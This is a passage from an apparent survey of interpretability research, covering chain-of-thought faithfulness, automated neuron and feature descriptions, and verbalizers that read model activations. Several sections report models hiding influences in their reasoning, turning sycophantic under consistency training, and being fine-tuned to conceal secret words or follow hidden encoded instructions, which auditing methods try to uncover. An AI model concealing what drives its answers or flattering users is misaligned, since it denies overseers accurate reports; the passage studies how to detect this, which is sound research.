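Suppose p is 0.10 with no hint and the original steps. Adding the hint but keeping those steps raises p to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Leaving out the hint but using the steps it produced raises p from 0.10 to 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.35. In the experiments with the professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for every small model and dataset. The hint changed the answer by changing the steps, even though the steps never named the professor.

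This counts against the claim that such steps are always invented after the decision. It also describes how an influence can stay hidden when the reader sees an argument that affected the answer, but not why the model argued that way. Whether this is unfaithful depends on whether a faithful explanation must include every important cause, which is what an auditor looking for improper influences needs.

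The study also used an inaccurate language model to judge whether explanations mentioned the hint. Its precision was 36 percent and its recall was 31 percent, so most of the mentions it reported were wrong and it missed most of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and unlearning tests using only explanations that contained no hint-related words, and their conclusions held.

*Thought Branches* (2025) describes a way to find where a hint influences a model's written reasoning. The method cuts the reasoning off after different sentences, has the model continue many times from each point, and compares the answers. A sudden shift in the answers after one sentence would suggest that the hint had its effect there, while a gradual drift would suggest that it slightly biased every step.

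### Training for better scores

In 2020, Hase and colleagues tried to train models to do better on such a test by rewarding explanations that helped an observer predict the model's answer and penalising those that leaked it. In one case leakage fell from 85.6 to 75.2 percent, but only one of four changes in leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) was statistically significant.

In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced G-TEx, which uses highlighted words to guide the written explanation. They first train a network only to predict labels and use its attention weights to find the words that mattered most, which become the highlights. They then connect these words in a graph, add a layer that passes information along the connections, and train the combined network to write both a label and an explanation.

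The paper reports that G-TEx improves faithfulness by up to 12.18 percent, which is a difference in percentage points on the inserted-word test. For BART, a pretrained language model, failures on ComVE fell from 70.50 to 58.32 percent of all inputs. This failure rate depends on how often an insertion changes the prediction and how often the explanation then omits the inserted word. When the prediction changed, the omission rate fell only from 91.09 to 87.91 percent. Dividing the failure rates by the omission rates shows that the share of inputs with a changed prediction fell from about 77 to 66 percent. The 12-point gain therefore came mostly from insertions changing fewer predictions rather than from explanations mentioning the inserted word more often.

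The results on e-SNLI are better evidence for the method, although the main reported number is smaller. With T5 and highlighted phrases, total failures fell from 17.68 to 10.08 percent, and omissions fell from 47.70 to 33.25 percent. But guiding a generator towards important input words may make it more likely to copy words, which improves scores on this test. The highlights also come from the first network, while the finished system makes its own predictions.

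Hase and Potts train a model by rewarding chains of thought that let a second model predict how the first would answer an altered question. In one version, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the altered question does not. A good chain of thought cites the cue as an influence when, and only when, it changed the answer. If a chain of thought fails this test, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence and then trains on the new text. The method aims to make the model report when it relies on the professor's opinion, but the model can still rely on it.

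They measured success with √(recall × specificity), which is high only if the second model detects real influence and avoids false alarms. Training raised this score by 35 percentage points. Prediction accuracy improved by only 2 points when the questions were changed in more varied ways. The benefit did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer instead of for it, so the models had learned to disclose one kind of influence better than they had learned to explain their answers in general.

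In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three language models to do well on one faithfulness test at a time and then applied the others. Among tests that corrupt the reasoning steps, training on one improved results on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. Training on the unlearning test improved results on tests of the text more consistently, in 24 of 30 and 23 of 25 comparisons. If all the tests measured a single property, gains on one should have carried over to the others more regularly. A higher score on one test is therefore weak evidence of greater faithfulness in general.

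Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose making agreement between related outputs a general goal of training. In one form, the objective is

maximise L(θ) + λE[φ],

where θ stands for the model's weights, L rewards ordinary good performance, and φ is 0 when a set of outputs is consistent and −1 when it is not. The number λ sets how much consistency matters. For a chain of thought, the training program changes the factor that the steps called decisive and checks whether the answer changes as they imply. If a model says it refused a loan because of low income, but still refuses after the income doubles, φ is −1.

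This training repeats the inspector's experiment and penalizes the model for failing it. Training could remove the inconsistency by correcting the explanation, or by changing the decision so that income does matter. A model might also avoid the penalty by making statements too vague to contradict. For this reason, Pres and colleagues warn of overly cautious outputs and recommend also rewarding helpful and specific answers. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user whether or not the user was right.

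## Language models that describe neurons and features (2022–2026)

From 2022 onwards, researchers also generated feature descriptions, which are short texts about what makes a neuron or other internal unit respond. Unlike a stated reason, which explains one answer, a feature description covers every input, so researchers can test it on many.

### Captions for vision neurons

The synthesized pictures of 2016 still needed someone to describe them. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) automated this step with MILAN, a system that works from real photographs. For each neuron, MILAN collects the 15 photographs that excite it most and marks the regions where it responded. A captioning network then proposes descriptions of what the regions have in common. MILAN picks the description d with the highest value of

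log p(d | E) − λ log p(d),

where E is the set of regions, p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe them with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron. The second term, with λ = 0.2, favours specific descriptions. Suppose a neuron responds to grass near animals. "Green things" might have a probability of 0.02 for its regions and 0.01 for neurons in general, while "grass near animals" has 0.015 and 0.0001. An ordinary captioning system would choose "green things". MILAN scores the two at −2.99 and −2.36, so it chooses "grass near animals".

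Hernandez and colleagues trained MILAN on 60,000 human descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven vision models. On networks not used in training, its descriptions were closer to human ones than labels from an older method with a fixed vocabulary. MILAN also made clear mistakes, such as describing a neuron that responded to brass instruments, among other things, as detecting "noodle dishes". For another neuron, which responded to both dog faces and cupcakes, it missed the cupcakes.

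The descriptions were still accurate enough to help repair a classifier. Hernandez and colleagues trained one on photographs, half of which had the correct class name printed in a corner. It got 58.8 percent right when tested on photographs with random class names. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined, and deleting 13 of those units raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Deleting units chosen without the descriptions raised it by less than one point. The researchers decided how many units to delete using photographs with random names, and the gain was 3.1 points when they decided without such photographs.

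### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Their procedure needed no human descriptions:

1. Run a large amount of text through GPT-2 XL and collect the excerpts that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 these excerpts, with the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask for a short description.
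3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some excerpts, and have it predict the activation at each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the description's score.

Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to "words about courts", and one test excerpt has five tokens:

| | The | judge | denied | bail | yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation (a) | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
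| Predicted activation (p) | 0 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

Both rows have a mean of 4. The correlation is

r = Σ(a − 4)(p − 4) / √(Σ(a − 4)² Σ(p − 4)²) = 62 / √(88 × 62) ≈ 0.84.

The score depends on the pattern of the predictions, not their scale, so halving every prediction would not change it. A wrong description can also score well on one excerpt. If GPT-4 had written "words about money" and predicted 10 for "bail" and 0 for everything else, the correlation would still be 0.72. The actual procedure therefore combined several excerpts, some with high activations and some chosen at random.

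Bills and colleagues described all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the average was only 0.151, according to Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary of the work that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting and that people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. Scores improved when a stronger model wrote the descriptions, or when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's responses to them.

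### Features instead of neurons

Some descriptions scored poorly because the neurons had no single meaning to describe. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts. It turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers, f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_d f + b_d. In a common version, training minimises

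‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of f to zero. Each entry is called a feature, and the matching column of W_d is the direction that the feature adds to the activation. A sparse autoencoder produces only numbers, so a person or a language model still has to describe each feature. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, studied autoencoders with up to hundreds of thousands of features, with fewer than 60 active at a time. Their descriptions of features scored much higher than their descriptions of neurons.

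### Cheaper scores and trained describers

Predicting an activation for every token is expensive. In July 2024 EleutherAI, an open-source research group, estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own. Its method treats a description as a classifier that should separate text that activates the feature from text that does not.

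EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a test contains ten excerpts with "don't stop", ten with "won't stop" and 20 with other uses of "stop". The description "the word stop" matches all 40, including every activating excerpt, but half of its matches are wrong. The description "stop after don't" has no wrong matches but misses half of the activating excerpts.

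Paulo and colleagues compared several ways of scoring a description. They also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the text that activated the features.

| Method | Task for the scoring model | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation at every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Pick the excerpts that activate the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
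| Fuzzing | Pick the excerpts in which the right tokens are highlighted | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Measure the similarity between description and excerpt | $50 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing thus agreed best with human judgments and used far less compute than simulation. But tests that use little compute can fail to detect that a description is too broad. For example, if a feature fires on only some uses of "stop", the description "the word stop" is too broad, but few randomly chosen excerpts contain the word, so the test would rarely expose the error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds excerpts in which the feature does not fire but a similar feature does. The structure of the test data can also give away the answer, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines such shortcuts.

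Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce also used simulation, but trained smaller models to do it. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to predict activations from descriptions. They then used GPT-4o mini to write 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, selected the best with the Llama model, and trained another model on these to write descriptions. For the final database, this model wrote 25 candidates for each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, separately for positive and negative activations, at a total cost of about $0.046 per neuron.

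Sampling many candidate descriptions helps because their quality varies widely. For one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments containing "ab" scored 0.86. On 100 neurons, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for those of a human expert who could revise them after seeing their scores. When a larger Llama model without the special training did the scoring, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automated descriptions still scored higher, but a score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which model produced it. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained scorer may learn links between descriptions and activations that people would not recognise.

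### What the strongest examples leave out

Choi and colleagues wrote and scored their descriptions mostly from the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly, which they acknowledge don't represent its full behaviour. Paulo and colleagues tested descriptions on ten levels of activation. Descriptions based only on the top excerpts were concise and good at ruling out irrelevant text, but they became less accurate as activations got weaker. Sampling excerpts from all levels improved the average scores, though some descriptions were then too vague to be useful.

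More recent work often samples from the whole range of activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows the describer up to ten top-activating excerpts and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups documents by how strongly they activate a feature, then asks a language model to predict each document's group from the description. A description that covers only the strongest activations should do badly on this test.

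Wider sampling does not help if the describer must fit several meanings into one sentence. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) discusses PRISM, a method that can give a unit several descriptions. It also cites evidence that a unit may represent different concepts at different strengths. If so, even a correct list of meanings would be incomplete.

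### High scores for false descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the OpenAI descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list words that fitted each description, put the words into sentences and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched for text that made the neuron fire and checked whether it fitted the description. The neurons fired on 64 percent of the words and phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50 percent of the words and phrases they fired on fitted the descriptions. A neuron described as responding to "days of the week" fired for "Wednesday" in one sentence but not for "Thursday" in another.

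The original scores missed these errors because they came from only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as responding to "2000 and 2001". If one in every 1,000 excerpts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent, so the false half of the description would almost always go untested.

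Some descriptions are too vague to test properly. For example, Huang and colleagues ask whether the description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30 percent of the OpenAI descriptions contained the phrase "related to". The prompt used to screen reference descriptions for *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a system that generates descriptions from a feature's internal representation, tells the judge to be wary of words such as "things" and "terms".

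Huang and colleagues also tested whether the described neurons affected the model's answers. For example, GPT-2 XL might complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The researchers replaced the values of selected neurons with the values the same neurons had when the model read "The year after 2000 is". If these neurons carried the year, the answer should change to "2001". They ran similar tests with numbers, verb tenses and capital cities.

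On most tasks, changing neurons selected by their descriptions altered the answers about as often as changing randomly selected neurons. Changing neurons selected because their activations tracked the relevant words had much larger effects, so the layers contained usable information that the descriptions did not help locate. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. These results are evidence against using the descriptions to edit a model, but part of the problem may be the choice to explain single neurons.

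### What a unit does to the output

A description of the inputs that activate a unit can be correct without explaining what the unit does. In Pythia, a small language model, EleutherAI found a feature that fired on function words and punctuation with no obvious pattern. But it raised the probability of "her", "she" and "herself", so "promotes female pronouns" was a better description than any summary of its inputs.

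Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, proposed two cheap ways to write such descriptions. The first calculates

w = W_U LayerNorm(v),

where v is the feature's direction, LayerNorm rescales it, and W_U is the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activation into a score for every possible next token. The highest entries of w show which tokens the feature promotes. The second method amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a description.

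Knowing both what text activates a feature and what words it promotes can clarify what the feature represents. For example, one feature fired mainly on text about business and competition and promoted words about war, which suggests that it represents war in expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the target model wrote text, then repeated this with two randomly chosen features. A judge model had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

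Descriptions based on activating excerpts usually did better on the input test, and those based on promoted tokens did better on the output test, sometimes by 15 to 30 percentage points. For Gemma 2, an open Google model, combining both kinds of evidence scored 6 to 10 points higher on each test than the best single method. The researchers compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. They found that 41 percent of the pairs were similar and 13 percent had no clear relation.

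Output-based descriptions can also help with "dead" features, which never fired on the text researchers had tried. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built new prompts from the tokens these features promote. The prompts activated 62 percent of the dead features in Gemma 2's main stream of activations, but only 9.1 percent of those in its feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and a single token, so they reveal little about when these features would fire in ordinary text.

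For vision models, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) shows the describer the images that activate a feature most and, as evidence of the feature's effect on outputs, reconstructions in which the feature is stronger or weaker. A language model then uses the description to predict which of two new images activates the feature more. This tests whether seeing the reconstructions leads to better descriptions of what activates the feature.

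### Whether the model needs the feature

Amplifying a feature shows what it can do to the output, but the model may not depend on that feature for ordinary answers. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested this by removing features from GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with the right name. Removing features that responded strongly to particular names reduced the model's preference for the correct name, but the model still got 98 percent of the test sentences right with fifteen removed at once.

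The more selectively a feature responded to one name, the less it tended to affect the answer (a correlation of −0.56). When Munigety reworded the sentences, the features fired as before, but their effects became much weaker. The study covers only one small model and one task, but it shows that a description can remain accurate about when a feature fires while becoming a worse guide to what the feature does.

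Feldhus and Kopf concluded in 2025 that most automated scores were still correlational, meaning they did not test a unit's effects. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats every description as a hypothesis and collects newer ways to test it. One, from *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), is to check whether the same description also fits unrelated features. Another is to repeat the procedure on an untrained network with random weights. If that network's features get equally good scores, the scores are not evidence that the descriptions capture something the trained model learned.

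### Programs instead of sentences

Huang and colleagues suggested that a programming language might be better than English for writing explanations because its meaning is exact. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) tried this on attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw information from, and the weights add up to 1. Claude Sonnet 4 was given examples of a head's weights and wrote a Python program to predict them from the text alone. Writing programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

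Hayes and colleagues measured the fit as

IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â),

where A holds the real weights, Â holds the program's weights, and the sums run over all pairs of tokens. If a head divides its attention 0.8 to 0.2 between two tokens and the program predicts 1 to 0, the IoU is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. With the best program for each head, the reported average for GPT-2 was 0.69 in the main results and 0.61 in the appendix. For about 96 percent of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head.

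Unlike a sentence, a program can replace the component it describes. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs, starting with the best matches, raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by as little as 16 percent. When the programs came from the wrong category, replacing only 5 to 10 percent of the heads raised it by more than 1,000 percent.

However, many of the best-fitting programs mostly direct attention to the first token. Some of the heads they describe may do little, since switching off the first quarter of heads in TinyLlama, a small language model, did about as much damage as replacing them with programs. The programs had a clearer advantage once the replacements reached heads that mattered more. Even a program that matched a head's attention perfectly would explain only where the head gets its information, because the head still uses its original weights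 to determine what it passes on.

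## Language models that answer questions about activations (2024–2026)

Feature descriptions cover one unit at a time. From 2024, researchers also used language models, called verbalizers, to describe whole activations and answer questions about them, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The person asking usually has the input text already, so an answer is most valuable when it contains privileged information, meaning facts about the target model that can be read from its internals but not from the input text alone. Suppose a bank inspector asks about an activation in a model that processes loan applications. "The model predicts that this applicant will default" would be privileged information, but "The applicant lives in the northern district" would not, because the address is on the application form.

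### Putting an activation in place of a word

Because every layer of a language model works with vectors of the same length, a researcher can overwrite the vector for one token with an activation from elsewhere. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, used this to make models describe activations without any extra training:

1. Run the target model on a text, such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", and save the activation for the last token at one layer.
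2. Write a second prompt that invites the kind of answer wanted and contains a placeholder. To get a description, they listed three names, each followed by a short description, and ended with "x".
3. Run the model on the second prompt, but overwrite the activation for "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue writing.

Activations from the first two layers of Vicuna 13B, an open language model, produced "Country in the United Kingdom", which fits Wales. Activations from layer 4 produced a description of a title held by female sovereigns and queens consort, and those from layer 6 produced a description of Diana as the first wife of Prince Charles. The model seems to combine the words of a name gradually over its first few layers.

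However, the activation at layer 6 may have encoded little more than the name, and the layers that ran after the insertion may have supplied the information about the marriage. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that this later computation can add information. Their design guarantees only that nothing else from the original text reaches the second prompt, so the activation must contain enough for the model to produce its answer.

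The Patchscopes paper also tested whether activations could yield specific facts. For example, inserting the activation for "States", from a sentence about the United States, in place of x in the prompt "The largest city in x" should produce "New York City" within the next 20 tokens. The paper compared this method on 12 kinds of fact with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict one of a fixed set of answers from an activation. Patchscopes was significantly more accurate on six kinds and less accurate on one. It named companies' chief executives correctly 47.8 percent of the time, compared with 5.0 percent for the probe. The comparison gave Patchscopes an advantage, because an answer counted as correct if inserting the activation at any layer produced it. Six of the 12 kinds of fact also had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a probe.

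In another experiment, inserting an activation improved the model's answers. Vicuna often failed on questions such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script, even when it could name both the company and its chief executive. The researchers took the activation from the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script" and inserted it into the rest of the question, where the company's name would go. Accuracy on 46 such questions rose from 19.57 to 50 percent, compared with 35.71 percent when the model reasoned step by step. The activation evidently stood in for "Microsoft". But the researchers had to know where to divide each question, and they again counted a question as answered correctly if any combination of layers worked.

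Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a similar method at about the same time. They inserted an activation into five placeholders in a prompt for Llama 2 and started the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". The reply often ran on beyond what the activation contained. An activation might encode only "Mount Everest", for example, while the model writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". They therefore scored each word t_i of the reply by

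P(t_i | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(t_i | prompt, earlier words).

If "Everest" has a probability of 0.90 with the activation and 0.01 without it, its score is 0.89, so the word depends on the activation. If "attraction" has a probability of 0.80 with the activation and 0.75 without it, its score is 0.05, so the word mostly follows from "popular tourist". But the score cannot detect every addition. If the reply began with "Nepal", that word would score highly even if the activation encoded only the mountain and the model's later layers supplied the country.

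To measure SelfIE's accuracy, Chen, Vondrick and Mao tested whether it could identify which of two states an object was in at the end of short stories from a text-based game. It was right 60 to 80 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing, and did about as well as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. A careful reader could have worked out the answers from the stories, so the test did not require information available only from the activations.

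### Training on questions and answers

An untrained model has never had to read a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained one to do so. The main difficulty, as Pan and colleagues explain, was that no dataset paired activations with descriptions of what they contain. They created one by telling the target model how to behave:

1. Put an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, before an ordinary message.
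2. Run the target model and save its activations.
3. Have a GPT model write questions and answers about the instruction.
4. Train a copy of the target model to give those answers when it receives the activations and the questions.

In one example, the instruction is to give a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics, and the user then asks whether there is a thought-provoking idea to discuss. The verbalizer has to use the activations to answer a question about how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics. Pan and colleagues called the training method Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). It inserts a layer's activations for all the tokens in a passage, whereas Patchscopes inserts only one token's.

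Some of the activations come only from the conversation after the instruction, so the verbalizer has to detect the instruction's influence on later tokens. But every correct answer in the training data comes from an instruction the target model had read. This training therefore teaches a verbalizer to recover facts about the input, and it can report anything else only by generalising.

### Activation Oracles

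In December 2025 Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to improve that generalisation by training on more varied tasks. Their mixture contained about one million examples:

| Training task | Source of the activations | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions | Conversations from the LatentQA dataset | Answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" |
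| Classification | Texts from seven existing datasets | Answer yes or no to questions such as "Is this statement true?" |
| Context prediction | One to 20 consecutive tokens of ordinary text or chat | Write the tokens that came before or after |

The last task needs no human or AI labels, so any text can supply more examples. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

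Overwriting the placeholder made activations grow too large during training, so Karvonen and colleagues added the saved activation instead:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where v is the saved activation, h is the placeholder's own activation and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the formula shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. Activations from different layers, which can differ greatly in size, thus all arrive at the same scale.

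The main tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) to keep secrets. The oracles had not been trained on activations from these versions. In one test, 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. This is good evidence of privileged information, because the word did not appear in the prompt or the model's replies.

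In another test, a Llama model followed hidden instructions written in base64, a standard way of encoding text. The oracle was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier internal method. This result is weaker evidence, because anyone can decode base64 and read the instruction in the prompt. In a third test, the oracle also did better than earlier internal methods at identifying the user gender a model had learned to assume. On one of the three tests, however, the oracle did worse than a method that used no internals and instead had the model complete a message beginning with words such as "The secret is".

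Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give bad advice in one area, such as risky finance. They subtracted each original model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version and gave the oracle the difference. An auditing agent that read the oracle's answers scored 2 out of 5 on average, which meant it had identified the area. An existing method did equally well but needed adjusting for each task.

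More variety in the training data seems to help. A model trained on 400,000 examples that included context prediction did better on most tests than one trained on 400,000 examples without it. A model trained on the full set of one million examples did best overall.

### Answering from the input text alone

A verbalizer that answers correctly may be reporting something the target model computed, or it may have identified the input and answered from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., ICML 2026) introduces controls to separate these explanations. It starts with six fact-finding tasks from earlier verbalizer papers, such as naming a country's currency. The verbalizer receives activations from a text that mentions the country, while an ordinary copy of the same model receives only the text.

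| Method | Average accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Average accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Results on individual tasks varied more. With Llama, LIT did better than the text-only model at naming athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) but worse at naming the country a food comes from (0.45 against 0.58).

This control shows that high accuracy on these tasks is not evidence of privileged information. LIT still needed the activations to identify which country the text was about, because it never received the text. But the target and the verbalizer were copies of the same model, so either could have supplied the currency.

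The second control tested whether activations preserve enough of the text for a verbalizer to work in this way. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from layer-15 activations. They gave the reconstructed text, without the activations, to an ordinary Llama model. When the reconstruction used every token's activations, Llama's average accuracy was 0.64, the same as LIT's.

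Reconstructions from a single activation were less accurate. The better of two reconstruction models averaged about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. But Patchscopes inserted each activation at every layer in turn and was scored as correct if any of the answers was right. With one attempt, from layer 15, it averaged about 0.10.

These results show that the text can be recovered from the activations, so a verbalizer could succeed by answering from the recovered text. This rules out the argument that a verbalizer must be reporting the target's reasoning because the activations no longer contain the text. The results don't show that verbalizers actually recover the text.

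### Facts that only one model has learned

Testing whether a verbalizer reports information from the target model's activations or from its own training requires the two models to have learned different facts. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues therefore created PersonaQA, a set of biographies and interviews about invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They fine-tuned only the target model on these texts, then gave the verbalizer the target model's activations from prompts that named a person but included none of the facts.

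In the first version, the facts matched common associations with the names. LIT named the right country 72 percent of the time. A model given only the text, and never trained on facts about these people, was right 36 percent of the time, so some answers were easy to guess from the name.

The second version shuffled the facts among the people. LIT's accuracy was between 0.00 and 0.08 on all six questions. When the verbalizer read activations from a target trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, apparently because it based its answers on the names. Patchscopes reached 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games, probably because it had many attempts at questions with few common answers.

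The third version used made-up people and facts, so ordinary associations were no help. After training, the target model could answer questions about them, but LIT and Patchscopes both scored 0.00 on every question.

A score of zero may mean that the activation didn't contain the answer, rather than that the verbalizer failed to read it. The target may not retrieve a person's favourite food until it is asked about it, in which case an activation from a prompt with only the name would not contain the answer. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues partly tested this by training linear probes on a larger version with 200 people and at most ten possible answers to each question. The probes scored about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.10 for random guessing, or slightly more for questions with fewer possible answers. The activations therefore contained some information about the facts, but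 perhaps not much.

The researchers then used the larger version to vary which model knew the facts:

| Which model had learned the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target (smaller version) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both models | 0.15–0.33, average 0.24 | 0.18–0.47, average 0.35 |
| Only the verbalizer | 0.12–0.45, average 0.27 | 0.24–0.50, average 0.37 |

When only the verbalizer had learned the facts, a faithful translation of the target's activations should have scored zero, because the target had never encountered the answers. Instead, both methods scored about as well as when the target had learned the facts. The scores when both models had learned the facts therefore don't show that the verbalizer got its answers from the target. Some correct answers may have been guesses among the ten options, but the verbalizer still gave facts from its own training as a description of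 another model's activation.

A verbalizer's statement can be true of the world and still misdescribe the target model. For example, suppose a verbalizer used to inspect a bank's model has learned that borrowers in a certain district often default. It might output this claim whenever it detects the district's name, even if the bank's model has never learned this.

The experiments used models with eight billion parameters and mainly tested short factual answers, although Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues report the same trends on other tasks. The experiments covered only Patchscopes and LIT, which are older than Activation Oracles. Li and colleagues suggest that future tests use inputs to which the target and the verbalizer would give different answers. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when given the target's activations, it is probably reading the target's knowledge.

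Karvonen and colleagues repeated the PersonaQA experiment with their oracles. The original dataset was not public, so they built their own shuffled version with 100 invented people and ordinary answers such as pizza. They trained each oracle on an original model, then applied it to a copy that had been trained on facts about these people, so the oracle had not been trained on those facts. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent without oracle training to about 14 percent with the full training mixture. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent, though narrower training worked about as well.

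These results suggest that trained verbalizers can convey some privileged information. They don't directly contradict the scores of 0.00, which came from made-up answers that are much harder to guess. The closest comparison is with the earlier shuffled version, on which LIT averaged about 0.03. On open models, the oracles were still wrong about six times out of seven. The target models may be partly responsible, since they answered over 80 percent of open-ended questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions.

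### Do models explain themselves better?

Verbalizers usually start as copies of the target model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps. Its privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than a different model trained to explain the same computations. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats this as a core hypothesis in research on the internal mechanisms of AI models.

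For each task, the researchers first obtained correct answers by experiment and then trained models to predict them. In the first task, the explainer received the direction of a sparse-autoencoder feature in Llama-3.1-8B and had to describe what text activates it. A judge model compared this description with an existing one. The explainer also had to describe whole activations, which it had not seen in training. The researchers scored those descriptions by simulation, as OpenAI had scored neuron descriptions, and multiplied the correlations by 100.

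| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Features (judge's score) | Whole activations (simulator's score) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, mapping starts at random | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, mapping trained in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| SelfIE, no training | 40.1 | 43.3 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

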